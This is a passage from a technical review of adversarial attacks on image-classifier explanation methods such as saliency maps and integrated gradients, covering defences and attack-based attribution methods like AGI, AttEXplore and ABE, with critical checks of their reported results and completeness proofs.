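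Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) derive a similar result for a simple two-layer network in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*. The network's saliency map is most sensitive along the weights of a single hidden unit, while the gradient mixes the weights of all the units. They also measured the angle between these two directions on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and describe them as orthogonal. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two random directions in 3,072 dimensions are also nearly orthogonal.

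Ghorbani and colleagues also attribute the attacks' success to the number of features. In a one-layer model, a sign step changes every saliency score by the same percentage, which grows with the number of features, so the pattern of the heatmap does not change. They divide each heatmap by its total before comparing it, which would cancel this effect, so the argument does not explain their results.

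### A new objective for the PGD loop

An explanation attack can keep PGD's sign steps and its clipping to the budget, and replace only the loss. Writing Φ for the heatmap, D for a distance between heatmaps and γ for the weight of the penalty, the attack maximises

$$J(x') = D\big(\Phi(x),\Phi(x')\big)-\gamma\,\|f(x')-f(x)\|^2, \qquad x^{t+1}=\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla J(x^t)\big)\Big)$$

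With the squared L2 distance as D, swapping the two features in the example gives J = 0.43, while the FGSM step gives J = −0.0001γ. If γ is too small, the output drifts, which would justify a change in the heatmap, and if it is too large, the attack barely changes the input.

An attack that starts at the clean image stays there, because the squared distance and the penalty are both at their minimum of zero and so have zero gradients. A random start solves this.

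The other problem is the ReLU, the unit in most image classifiers that outputs z when z is positive and zero otherwise. Because a ReLU network is piecewise linear, the saliency map of a logit changes only at the borders between linear regions. The map's derivative is zero everywhere else, so the attack has no gradient to follow.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, therefore compute the attack on a copy of the network that uses softplus, a smooth approximation of the ReLU:

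$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z)=\frac1\beta\ln\big(1+e^{\beta z}\big)$$

At z = 0.1 and β = 10, softplus has a slope of 0.73, compared with 1 for the ReLU, and a second derivative of about 2. At β = 100, the slope is almost exactly 1, but the second derivative falls to 0.005. Raising β therefore makes the copy more like the real network but gives the attack a less useful gradient. Dombrowski and colleagues raise β from 10 to 100 during the run, which works slightly better than a fixed value, and then test the finished image on the original ReLU network.

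### Moving the highlights off the object

Ghorbani and colleagues designed three attacks, which differ only in the quantity they maximise. The top-k attack lowers the share of the total score on the k pixels that originally ranked highest. The mass-centre attack moves the heatmap's centre of mass, the average pixel position weighted by score. The targeted attack raises the share of the score inside a region the attacker chooses.

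Suppose a row of three pixels has scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Its centre of mass is at 1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.5. If an attack reverses the scores, the centre moves to 2.5, the first pixel's share falls from 0.6 to 0.1, and the third's rises from 0.1 to 0.6. Any of the three attacks could produce this change.

None of the three attacks has a penalty on the output. Each runs for 300 steps, discards the intermediate images whose predicted class has changed, and returns the remaining image whose heatmap changed most. The logit could still change under this rule, although Ghorbani and colleagues report no significant change in confidence.

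The top-k and mass-centre attacks were tested on 512 ImageNet photographs with saliency maps, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, using random-sign noise at the full budget as a control. At a budget of 8 grey levels, this noise alone left less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scored pixels still in the top 1,000. Both attacks did far more damage, and integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack.

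The mass-centre attack changed the heatmaps most visibly, while the noise left their overall shape much the same. How far the centre of mass moves is therefore a useful measure alongside top-k overlap.

The targeted attack has no average result, because each picture needs its own target region. In one example, the network correctly classified a photograph of a trailer truck. A perturbation of at most 8 grey levels moved the focus of all three kinds of heatmap to a cloud above the truck without changing the prediction.

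Attacks can also change explanations that are not heatmaps, such as influence functions, which estimate which training images mattered most for a prediction. On 200 pictures of roses and sunflowers, an average of only two of the five most influential training images remained in the top five after a single sign step of 8 grey levels.

Ghorbani and colleagues say the network causes these changes, not the saliency map, which correctly measures the sensitivity at each input. This is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't justify using the map to draw conclusions about trucks in general.

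### Forcing a chosen heatmap

Dombrowski and colleagues' attack reproduces a complete target heatmap Φ* by minimising

$$\mathcal L=\|\Phi(x')-\Phi^*\|^2+\gamma\,\|f(x')-f(x)\|^2$$

The attack has no fixed epsilon, so it is difficult to compare with PGD at the same strength. The program clips each image to the valid pixel range, and small steps keep the total change hard to see.

"Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame" tested six attribution methods, each on 100 pairs of ImageNet photographs, by altering one photograph so that its heatmap matched the other's. On the VGG-16 network, for example, the attack gave a picture of a dog a cat-shaped heatmap. Every altered picture kept its class, and the median change in the vector of class probabilities was around 0.001. The attack also worked on three other networks. In another demonstration, the new heatmap spells out a sentence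 saying that the explanation was manipulated.

A heatmap manipulated to show a readable sentence is stronger evidence than a fall in top-k overlap, because random noise can also reduce the overlap but will not produce a sentence.

Logits can change even when the probabilities don't. Adding 5 to every logit raises the truck logit by 5 but leaves the softmax output unchanged. If the heatmap explains a logit, the penalty should therefore keep that logit steady. The integrated gradients scores then have nearly the same total, by completeness, so the attack can only redistribute them.

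The two terms of the loss also differ greatly in scale. In a heatmap of 224 by 224 pixels whose scores sum to 1, the average score is about 0.00002, and its square is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. This probably explains why Dombrowski and colleagues multiply the heatmap error by 10¹¹.

The amount of computation an attack needs depends on the attribution method. Attacking a saliency map took 1,500 steps with one gradient each. Attacking integrated gradients took 500 steps with 30 points on the line, or 15,000 gradients, and the program has to differentiate through all of them again.

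### Curvature

Inputs with the same output form a contour of the model, like a line of equal height on a map. The gradient is always at right angles to the contour, so if the contour bends sharply, a short move along it turns the gradient while the output stays constant. Dombrowski and colleagues turn this into a bound for softplus networks. If n(x) is the gradient scaled to length 1, and p and q are nearby points on the same contour, then

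$$\|n(p)-n(q)\|\;\le\;|\lambda_{max}|\;d(p,q)\;\le\;\beta\,C\,d(p,q)$$

Here d is the distance along the contour, λ_max is the sharpest curvature nearby, and C depends on the network's weights.

In the two-feature model, curvature is greatest where the features are equal, and its value there is β/√2. The table shows how swapping the features, from (1.01, 1.00) to (1.00, 1.01), changes the gradient at different values of β. The output is the same at both points in every row.

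| β | Saliency map before | Saliency map after | Turn | Sharpest curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5025, 0.4975) | (0.4975, 0.5025) | 0.6° | 0.7 |
| 10 | (0.525, 0.475) | (0.475, 0.525) | 5.7° | 7.1 |
| 100 | (0.731, 0.269) | (0.269, 0.731) | 50° | 71 |
| ReLU version | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 90° | unbounded |

The last row is the exact maximum of the two features, which a ReLU network can compute as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Its contour has a corner, with the two inputs on either side.

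At β = 1, the bound is almost exact. The points are 0.0141 apart, so the bound is 0.707 × 0.0141 = 0.010, which matches the actual change in the scaled gradient. In a deep network, C is usually too large for such a close fit, so the bound mainly shows that a lower β limits how far an attacker can turn the gradient. The bound applies to saliency maps, but the experiments found similar weaknesses in the other methods.

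An attacker who controls the model can leave the image unchanged. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves that retraining the model can manipulate explanations arbitrarily, because real data fill only a thin surface within the space of possible inputs. Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, are always equal in the data. The models x₁, x₂ and 5x₁ − 4x₂ then give the same output for every real input, but their saliency maps are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (5, −4). Perturbing images does not protect against this manipulation.

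### A wrong prediction with an innocent heatmap

Some people use heatmaps to spot adversarial examples, because an ordinary attack often leaves a strange one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, show how an attacker can avoid this. Their attack, ADV², changes the prediction to a chosen class t and keeps the heatmap close to a chosen map m:

$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\; -\log f_t(x')+\lambda\,\|\Phi(x')-m\|_2^2$$

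Usually m is the heatmap of the clean image. The program first runs about 400 steps of ordinary PGD to reach the wrong class, then adds the heatmap term.

Zhang and colleagues tested ADV² on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and two networks. It made the networks predict the target class 96% to 100% of the time, about as often as PGD. They tested four explanation methods: saliency maps; class activation mapping (CAM); MASK, which searches for the parts of an image whose removal lowers the prediction; and RTS, which trains a second network to produce heatmaps. The intersection over union between the attacked and clean images' heatmaps averaged above 0.5 for all four methods and above 0.9 for RTS.

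A heatmap that looks normal after an attack may still be faithful. If the attack makes a truck look like a ship by altering pixels on the truck, a faithful heatmap for "ship" should also highlight the truck. Zhang and colleagues ran a more revealing test, in which the attack targeted a random wrong class and a heatmap concentrated on a random patch. CAM's heatmaps ended at an average distance of 0.04 from the patch and 0.50 from the clean heatmap. Saliency maps were harder to control, with distances of 0.10 and 0.16. Even here, the attack may have made the network rely on the patch. Removing the patch and checking whether the prediction stays the same would help to show whether it did.

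For integrated gradients, they argue that a large change in the output requires a large change in the heatmap. This follows directly from completeness when both heatmaps explain the same output. But a change of 1 in the output, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a colour photograph, changes each value by less than 0.00001, which is too small to see.

Zheng, Li and Liu describe A-SAGE, a similar attack on vision transformers, in *Manipulating the Mind's Eye* (AAAI 2026). They present it as the first attack with both objectives, although ADV² is years older. A-SAGE adds two terms to a loss that lowers the model's confidence in the correct class. One term spreads the transformer's attention evenly over the image. The other lowers the relevance scores of the patches that initially mattered most and raises those of the rest. These scores come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP),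 which passes the output backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs.

Zheng and colleagues compare A-SAGE's heatmaps with those of MI-FGSM, which ABE calls MIM. MI-FGSM makes the heatmap diffuse and noisy, whereas A-SAGE, they say, turns it into a coherent but false justification of the wrong class. In one example, a network misclassifies an espresso as eggnog and its heatmap highlights the froth.

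The evidence for coherence consists of selected pictures. The quantitative result, a near-zero cosine similarity between the clean and attacked LRP heatmaps, would also hold if the attacked heatmap were full of noise. The loss does not reward coherence either. According to the published algorithm, it alters the heatmap for the correct class, not for the wrong class that the heatmap supposedly justifies.

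The evidence that A-SAGE fools other networks is better. With the transformer CaiT-S as the surrogate, it fooled ViT-B on 79.4% of images, compared with 14.8% for MI-FGSM. But with ViT-B as the surrogate, MI-FGSM fooled ResNet-50 more often, on 35.0% of images compared with 21.6% for A-SAGE. In a test with a third surrogate, adding the two explanation terms raised the average success rate on transformers from 76% to 83%, so most of the success came from the rest of the attack. These rates measure only wrong predictions, not whether the false heatmaps transfer.

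### Whether an attack carries over to other attribution methods

Attacking integrated gradients directly is slow, so a user may want to attack the saliency map instead and check whether the integrated gradients heatmap changes too. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020) tested this on a ResNet-50 with 200 ImageNet photographs. It measured the cosine distance between heatmaps, which is 0 when they have the same pattern and 1 when they are orthogonal as vectors.

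The table averages their results over budgets from 2 to 16 grey levels. The middle column comes from a mass-centre attack on the saliency map, and the last comes from top-k attacks on each method in turn, using 1,000 photographs. Uniform Gradient is a variant of SmoothGrad with uniformly distributed noise.

| Attribution method | Attack on the saliency map | Attack on the method itself |
|---|---|---|
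| Saliency map | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Uniform Gradient | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that attacks designed for the saliency map also work on integrated gradients, but less well on the smoothed methods. The result for integrated gradients is suspiciously good, because the transferred attacks did as much damage as the direct ones. Either the transfer is nearly perfect, or the direct attacks were weak because they ran for only 50 steps. A random-sign control would show how much of the change is due to noise alone.

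Zhang and colleagues found much less transfer between methods that use different information. An ADV² image that produced an innocent-looking saliency map gave a CAM heatmap at a distance of 0.24 from the clean one, no closer than the 0.22 from plain PGD. Images made for CAM did transfer partly to RTS, lowering the distance from 0.22 to 0.13.

An attack on the saliency map is therefore a reasonable, low-compute first test of integrated gradients. If the attack fails against integrated gradients, the user still needs one designed for that method. For methods such as MASK, the failure of an attack designed for another method is very weak evidence of stability.

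Zhang and colleagues suggest showing several kinds of heatmap together, so that an attacker has to fool all of them. They acknowledge that an attacker could optimise against the whole set.

### Smoothing the explanation

The curvature bound suggests computing the heatmap on a softplus copy of the network with a low β, while the original network still makes the predictions. Dombrowski and colleagues recommend a β of about 1. As they lowered β, the manipulated heatmaps returned to the originals. When they attacked the smoothed heatmaps directly, the results matched the attacker's target less closely than when they attacked unsmoothed ones.

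This defence takes one forward and one backward pass, the same as a saliency map. SmoothGrad has a similar effect but typically needs 10 to 50 gradients.

The drawback is that the heatmap describes a different model. At (1.01, 1.00), the ReLU version of the two-feature model depends only on the first feature, but the smoothed heatmap gives each feature about half the credit. The smoothed heatmap is stable because it does not reflect the small difference between the features that determines the output.

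Wang and colleagues prove that a SmoothGrad heatmap can change by at most 2F/σ² per unit of L2 distance between inputs, where F is the largest possible output and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If the output is a probability (F = 1) and σ is 0.2, this limit is 50. Changing every value of a 224-by-224 colour image by 4 grey levels gives an L2 distance of about 6, so the bound allows a change of 300. The smoothed gradient cannot be longer than about 4, so the bound guarantees nothing at that distance.

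SmoothGrad helped more against the top-k attack on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. It lowered the saliency map's cosine distance from 0.31 to 0.16 on ImageNet, but only from 0.23 to 0.21 on CIFAR-10.

### Training a network with steadier heatmaps

Wang and colleagues also compare three ways of training the network itself. Their own method, Smooth Surface Regularisation (SSR), penalises the curvature of the training loss. IG-NORM is a form of attributional training, which penalises unstable integrated gradients scores directly. The third is ordinary adversarial training with PGD. The table gives cosine distances under the top-k attack on CIFAR-10, averaged over the same budgets as before.

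| Training | Saliency map | Integrated gradients | Hours per epoch | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.23 | 0.20 | – | – |
| SSR | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 81.2% |
| PGD | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 82.9% |
| IG-NORM | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.44 | 49.5% |

The network trained with IG-NORM has by far the steadiest heatmaps, but it classifies only half of its training images correctly. Its heatmaps may be steady only because it has learned little. Wang and colleagues found IG-NORM slow to converge and sensitive to its starting weights, so a better training run might give different results.

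SSR is the cheapest of the three, but a stronger penalty is costly. Tripling it from 0.3 to 0.9 lowered training accuracy from 81% to 62%. Its link to the curvature argument is also looser than its name suggests. A ReLU network's logits have no second derivative to penalise, so SSR uses only the curvature that softmax adds to the loss. With two classes, the penalty is

$$\lambda_{max}=p(1-p)\,\|\nabla Z_1-\nabla Z_2\|_2^2$$

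where p is the probability of one class. This discourages steep logits on images the network is unsure about, but does not directly remove the corners where a saliency map jumps.

Adversarial training has the best evidence on large images. The top-k attack produced an average cosine distance of 0.10 for saliency maps and 0.06 for integrated gradients on an adversarially trained ImageNet ResNet-50, compared with 0.31 and 0.25 on the ordinary network. Kamath and colleagues' mixed results for ResNet-50 came from random noise, so they do not contradict this. Adversarial training takes a long time and lowers accuracy on clean images.

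Ghorbani and colleagues suggested thermometer encoding as another possible defence. It mostly masks gradients, so it might stop a simple explanation attack without making the heatmaps more stable.

### Running an explanation attack

Captum's documented robustness module has no explanation attack, and the fourteen attacks that ABE lists all target the prediction. Ghorbani, Dombrowski and Wang and their colleagues have each released code with their papers. A Captum user can also write the loop in PyTorch:

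1. Copy the model and replace every ReLU with softplus, starting with a β of 10.
2. Pick a random point within the budget and compute the saliency map of the explained logit there, with `create_graph=True` so that PyTorch can differentiate the map again.
3. Compute J, take a sign step that raises it, and clip the image to the budget and the valid pixel range.
4. Repeat the last two steps, computing the map at the new image each time and raising β gradually to 100.
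5. Give the final image to the original model, check that the explained logit has barely moved, and compute the heatmap with Captum.

If the attack changes the copy's heatmap but not the original's, the copy may be a poor approximation. Dombrowski and colleagues had to raise β from 30 to 300 for DenseNet-121, because at lower values the softplus heatmap did not resemble the ReLU one. Comparing the two heatmaps on the clean image at the final β reveals a poor approximation before the attack starts.

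## Using attack steps to compute attributions

Integrated gradients needs a reference input, and the usual choice, a black image, is arbitrary. An attack can replace it with a nearby image that the model classifies differently. The attack's steps also form a path between the original image and this new one, so a program can collect gradients while the attack runs.

### ABE's algorithm

ABE's general algorithm takes the model f, the image x, a number of steps T and the name of an update method. Line by line, it works as follows:

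1. Set the score of every pixel value to zero.
2. Repeat lines 3 to 6 for T steps.
3. Get a small change to the image from the update method, for example one step of BIM.
4. Compute the loss at the current image.
5. Multiply each pixel value's change by the slope of the loss, and add the product to its score.
6. Add the change to the image.

Line 7 closes the loop, and line 8 returns the scores:

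$$A_j=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Delta x_j^{t}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j}(x^{t})$$

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review of explanation methods, presents integrated gradients as nearly the same loop as the attack. The steps follow a straight line from the reference to the image, and the gradients are of the output instead of a loss.

Suppose a model's truck logit is 3x₁ − 2x₂, which equals 1 at the input (1, 1). ABE's example code uses minus the logit as the loss, so the loss has slopes of −3 and 2. A BIM step of size 0.1 changes the features by −0.1 and +0.1 and adds 0.3 and 0.2 to their attribution scores. After two steps, the logit is 0 and the scores are 0.6 and 0.4, which sum to 1, the amount the logit fell. With cross-entropy as the loss, the scores would sum to approximately the rise in cross-entropy.

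Integrated gradients with a reference of (0, 0) gives scores of 3 and −2, so the second feature counts against "truck". Its score from the attack is positive, because a BIM step always has the same sign as the slope it is multiplied by:

$$\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_j)\cdot g_j=\alpha\,|g_j|$$

The heatmap is therefore a sum of absolute slopes along the path. It shows how sensitive the output is to each pixel, but not whether the pixel supports the prediction.

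### From BIG to FAMPE

*An Adversarial Approach for Explaining the Predictions of Deep Neural Networks* (Rahnama and Tseng, 2020) ranks input features by how an attack on the network behaves. It predates AGI, although Zhu and colleagues call AGI the first method to combine robustness with attribution.

*Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) introduced Boundary-based Integrated Gradients (BIG). Adversarially robust models tend to have clearer heatmaps, and the paper links this to their gradients being closer to perpendicular to a nearby decision boundary. BIG gives ordinary models some of the same clarity by using a point on the boundary as its reference. The path from that point to the image is still straight.

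*Explaining Deep Neural Network Models with Adversarial Gradient Integration* (Pan, Li and Zhu, 2021) replaced the straight line with the path of the attack. Its method, AGI, moves the image toward a chosen wrong class until the model predicts that class. According to *TF AGI*, a third-party implementation, the resulting heatmap shows the features that separate the originally predicted class from many wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues object that the path may cross the boundaries of other classes first, which adds irrelevant gradients.

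*MFABA* (2023) explores the boundary with BIM and is much faster. *IG2* (2024) also integrates along a path that it builds from repeated gradients.

AttEXplore, published at ICLR 2024, computes its steps with an attack similar to SSA. Each step averages the gradients from 20 copies of the image with altered frequencies. Zhu and colleagues justify the alterations by treating a change to the input as a change to the model, the same justification given for SSA. This equivalence is limited in a deep network. Scaling an input has the same effect as scaling the first-layer weights attached to it, but it cannot reproduce changes to later layers.

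AttEXplore++ swaps in other transfer attacks, and ABE accepts any update method. *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (FAMPE; Yavari, Mohamadi et al., 2025) separates high frequencies from low ones and uses a parameter α, between 0 and 1, to set how strongly it weights the noise in each band. Its code places the cut-off so that the low band holds 90% of the image's spectral energy, not counting the constant component.

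A path from a photograph to a nearby image singles out the features that separate the classes. It also avoids the half-dark images between the photograph and a black reference. But the path may not stay very close to the photograph. Yavari and colleagues ran AttEXplore and FAMPE for ten steps of 0.05, and neither method's published equations include clipping, so a pixel could move by half its range if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

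### Swapping the attack inside AttEXplore

In the supplement to AttEXplore, Zhu and colleagues replaced the default attack with six others and tested a version with no attack. Each cell gives the insertion score (higher is better), then the deletion score (lower is better).

| Attack | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.396 / 0.042 | 0.258 / 0.046 | 0.212 / 0.031 |
| MIM | 0.398 / 0.041 | 0.261 / 0.045 | 0.214 / 0.030 |
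| PGD | 0.402 / 0.037 | 0.290 / 0.029 | 0.226 / 0.020 |
| DIM | 0.401 / 0.042 | 0.291 / 0.043 | 0.228 / 0.031 |
| NAA | 0.436 / 0.034 | 0.306 / 0.038 | 0.256 / 0.025 |
| SINIM | 0.442 / 0.031 | 0.313 / 0.029 | 0.256 / 0.023 |
| TIM | 0.394 / 0.034 | 0.323 / 0.035 | 0.251 / 0.027 |
| Default, similar to SSA | 0.464 / 0.031 | 0.402 / 0.031 | 0.310 / 0.024 |

The default has the best insertion score on all three networks, although PGD has a lower deletion score on two of them. MIM is barely better than no attack and worse than PGD, even though momentum greatly improves transfer.

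With a single step, the default attack scores 0.347 on ResNet-50, achieving 62% of the improvement from 0.258 to 0.402. On the other two networks, one step gives 40% and 54% of the improvement. The program computes this step's gradients around the original image, before the attack has moved it. A large part of the gain therefore comes from averaging gradients over altered copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does with noisy copies, rather than from following a path to the decision boundary.

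*Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (AttEXplore++; Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists ten attacks: PGD, MIM, MIG, DIM, SINIM, TIM, NAA, SIA, GRA and FSPS, a frequency-based attack. Its results table omits NAA and FSPS and adds BIM. The last column below gives each attack's average transfer from ResNet-50 to three other convolutional networks, taken from a benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues. The benchmark's figure for SINIM is for a version without the look-ahead.

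| Attack | Insertion, ResNet-50 | Deletion, ResNet-50 | Insertion, MaxViT-T | Transfer success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 0.271 | 0.044 | 0.457 | 29.3% |
| MIM | 0.286 | 0.057 | 0.407 | 49.6% |
| SIA | 0.287 | 0.049 | 0.455 | 90.0% |
| PGD | 0.302 | 0.032 | 0.540 | – |
| DIM | 0.327 | 0.065 | 0.396 | 64.8% |
| SINIM | 0.340 | 0.040 | 0.415 | 62.2% |
| TIM | 0.351 | 0.057 | 0.412 | 47.9% |
| MIG | 0.435 | 0.037 | 0.525 | 61.6% |
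| GRA | 0.438 | 0.035 | 0.636 | 83.3% |

Ranking the attacks by transferability agrees only loosely with ranking them by insertion score, although Zhu and colleagues conclude that stronger transferability plays a key role in better attribution. Across the eight attacks with a transfer figure, the rank correlation on ResNet-50 is 0.33. SIA transfers best but has one of the lowest insertion scores. On MaxViT-T, a vision transformer, five of the transfer attacks score below plain BIM.

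MIG and GRA have higher insertion scores than BIM on all five networks tested, and Zhu and colleagues report the same for ABE. MIG's success complicates the argument against reference inputs, because its update is an integrated gradients calculation and needs a reference, usually the black image that the attack was supposed to replace. GRA averages gradients over random points near the image, so smoothing may explain its score just as well as transferability does.

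AttEXplore++ uses whichever attack scored best on each network, which gives it an advantage over methods with one fixed setting. Its insertion scores are 2.5 to 7.2 percentage points higher than AttEXplore's, but its deletion scores are worse on all five networks. Used alone, MIG has a lower insertion score than AttEXplore on MaxViT-T, and GRA has a lower one on ViT-B.

### ABE's scores and speeds

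Zhu and colleagues compared fifteen attribution methods on ImageNet, eleven of which are shown in the table. LA (Local Attribution) uses attacks to search inputs near the image, and ISA (Iterative Search Attribution) alternates between gradient ascent and descent. Guided IG is a version of integrated gradients designed to avoid noisy gradients.

| Method | Insertion, ResNet-50 | Deletion, ResNet-50 | Images per second, ResNet-50 | Insertion, ViT-B | Deletion, ViT-B |
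|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.614 | 0.163 | 143.79 | 0.282 | 0.296 |
| ISA | 0.604 | 0.051 | 0.04 | 0.658 | 0.124 |
| LA | 0.550 | 0.047 | 0.04 | 0.607 | 0.073 |
| AttEXplore | 0.504 | 0.033 | 0.12 | 0.524 | 0.077 |
| AGI | 0.501 | 0.051 | 0.06 | 0.500 | 0.085 |
| MFABA | 0.320 | 0.056 | 8.83 | 0.398 | 0.184 |
| Saliency map | 0.315 | 0.057 | 24.76 | 0.337 | 0.098 |
| BIG | 0.291 | 0.047 | 0.13 | 0.471 | 0.113 |
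| SmoothGrad | 0.277 | 0.023 | 12.13 | 0.416 | 0.048 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.145 | 0.028 | 11.86 | 0.378 | 0.068 |
| Guided IG | 0.145 | 0.019 | 1.29 | 0.359 | 0.064 |

Zhu and colleagues say that methods satisfying the attribution axioms, such as ISA and AttEXplore, have higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores. The table only partly supports this. Grad-CAM, which does not satisfy the axioms, has a higher insertion score than ISA on ResNet-50 while running about 3,600 times as fast. Its insertion score is also slightly higher on MaxViT-T, at 0.744 to ISA's 0.738. ISA has a much better insertion score on ViT-B, and its deletion scores are better than Grad-CAM's on all five networks. But on ResNet-50, SmoothGrad and both versions of integrated gradients have better deletion scores than ISA.

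MFABA's scores are almost the same as the saliency map's on all three convolutional networks. One would expect this if the slopes change little along a short path, because a sum of absolute slopes then ranks the pixels almost exactly as the absolute saliency map does.

Results outside image classification are mixed. For text, Zhu and colleagues recommend a fast version of integrated gradients over the attack-based methods. On one of their two text models, AGI has a deletion score of 0.902 and an insertion score of 0.667 on film reviews, so the model is more confident as AGI's top-ranked words are removed than as they are added. In object detection, AttEXplore has the best scores, with 0.651 for insertion and 0.236 for deletion. The saliency map scores nearly as well, with 0.632 and 0.248, and runs over 200 times as fast.

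### Do the results replicate?

Zhiyu Zhu is first author on MFABA, AttEXplore, AttEXplore++ and ABE. Yavari and colleagues come closest to an independent replication, since they reran AGI and AttEXplore to compare them with FAMPE. The table gives insertion scores from the four papers that tested AttEXplore, all for ResNet-50 on ImageNet images.

| Method | AttEXplore paper | AttEXplore++ paper | ABE | FAMPE paper |
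|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.114 | 0.112 | 0.145 | 0.086 |
| Saliency map | 0.256 | 0.123 | 0.315 | – |
| AGI | 0.380 | 0.379 | 0.501 | 0.357 |
| AttEXplore | 0.420 | 0.412 | 0.504 | 0.349 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.254 | – | 0.614 | – |

AGI and AttEXplore score at least three times as high as integrated gradients in every column, so their advantage over that method has replicated. AttEXplore's lead over AGI has not replicated. Zhu and colleagues found a lead of four to six percentage points on three networks, but in Yavari and colleagues' tests, AttEXplore led by one point on Inception v3 and trailed slightly on ResNet-50, VGG-16 and MaxViT-T.

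This may be unfair to AttEXplore, because Yavari and colleagues repeat its published equation, in which the random frequency factors are implausibly large, and their code may implement that equation literally.

FAMPE's results are weaker than they look because Yavari and colleagues tried eleven values of α for each image and kept the highest insertion score and, separately, the lowest deletion score. Their reported average insertion gain over AttEXplore, 13.02%, matches the average for the three convolutional networks, but no single value of α beats AttEXplore on those networks. FAMPE outperforms AttEXplore with a fixed α on MaxViT-T, scoring 0.521 at its best setting compared with 0.465.

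The saliency map's score more than doubles between two columns, and Grad-CAM's rises from 0.254 to 0.614. The saliency map's score may differ because some programs rank pixels by absolute slopes and others by signed ones. If so, part of the advantage over integrated gradients may come from discarding signs, which sign-step attacks do automatically. Scoring the absolute values of an integrated gradients heatmap would be a simple control.

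The speed results conflict too. Zhu and colleagues originally reported 47.3 images per second for AttEXplore and 19.7 for integrated gradients. In ABE, integrated gradients is about 100 times as fast as AttEXplore on ResNet-50. Different hardware could change both speeds but should not cause such a large reversal. ABE's figures are more plausible, since AttEXplore's ten steps with 20 copies each require 200 gradients per image.

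### What insertion and deletion scores reward

Zhu and colleagues treat the insertion score as the main measure because removing pixels can mislead a network in the same way as an attack. The concern also applies to insertion, which starts by adding a few pixels to a blank image. The result looks nothing like a photograph, so the model's response to it may be weak evidence of how it classified the original.

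Both scores also depend on the shape of the heatmap. Grad-CAM highlights large connected regions, so insertion soon reveals a recognisable part of the object. SmoothGrad highlights more scattered pixels, and deleting these can damage texture across the whole image. This would explain why Grad-CAM does well on insertion and badly on deletion, while SmoothGrad does the reverse. The user could check whether a heatmap's score reflects the model by also scoring a plain disc in the middle of the image. If the disc does as well, the heatmap's score is poor evidence for the explanation.

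Scores from different models are not comparable either. Suppose one model outputs the larger of two features and another outputs the smaller, and both features are 1 in the input and 0 in the blank image. By symmetry, the order in which the program adds the features doesn't matter. The first model's output rises to 1 when the first feature is added and stays there, giving an insertion score of 0.75. The second model's output rises only when both features are present, so its score is 0.25. The explanations are equally good, and the scores differ only because the models combine their features differently.

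The attack-based methods also do well on infidelity, which ABE reports as INFD. On MaxViT-T, eight very different methods have nearly the same infidelity, between 0.56 and 0.59. An all-zero heatmap always predicts no change in the output, so its infidelity is the average squared change. The eight methods probably all produce very small attribution values, which would put their infidelity close to that same number. ABE should therefore report the all-zero heatmap as a baseline.

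### The completeness proof

Zhu and colleagues claim that ABE's algorithm satisfies completeness with any update method. In their proof, they state that each step changes the output by exactly the slope times the change in the input. This is true for a linear function, but otherwise it is only a first-order approximation.

For f(x) = x², moving from 0 to 1 in T equal steps gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}2\cdot\frac tT\cdot\frac1T=\frac{T-1}{T}$$

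With ten steps, the total is 0.9, but the output rises by 1. The proof starts at the reference, while the algorithm starts at the image being explained. Going in the algorithm's direction, from 1 to 0, with minus the output as the loss gives a total of (T + 1)/T for T steps, or 1.1 for ten. Both totals approach 1 as the steps shrink, so the claim holds for the integral but not for the program's loop.

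More steps do not fix the problem for AttEXplore, which ABE's table also lists as complete. AttEXplore multiplies each change by the average gradient at the altered copies instead of the gradient at the current image. Suppose f(x) = x³ and the two copies are 0.5x and 1.5x. The slopes of f at the copies are 0.75x² and 6.75x², which average 3.75x², while the slope at x is 3x². As x goes from 0 to 1, the total attribution approaches 1.25 as the steps shrink, but f changes by only 1.

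Completeness also doesn't determine how the total should be divided between features. For f = x₁x₂, moving from (0, 0) to (1, 1) along a straight line gives each feature a score of 0.5, while raising x₁ first and then x₂ gives scores of 0 and 1. Both results satisfy completeness. Two attacks that end at the same image can therefore produce different heatmaps, and completeness doesn't determine which is right. Using an attack replaces some of the arbitrariness in choosing a reference with arbitrariness in choosing the attack, step size and number of steps.

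The proof of a second axiom, Sensitivity, has a different gap. In ABE, Zhu and colleagues define the axiom as requiring a non-zero score for every feature that differs from the reference whenever the output differs, but their proof shows only that at least one feature has a non-zero score. The definition is also too strict, because a feature that the model ignores should score zero even if the attack changes it. The usual axiom, which AttEXplore uses, concerns two inputs that differ in a single feature, so it rarely applies to an attack, which typically changes nearly every pixel.

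### The impossibility theorems

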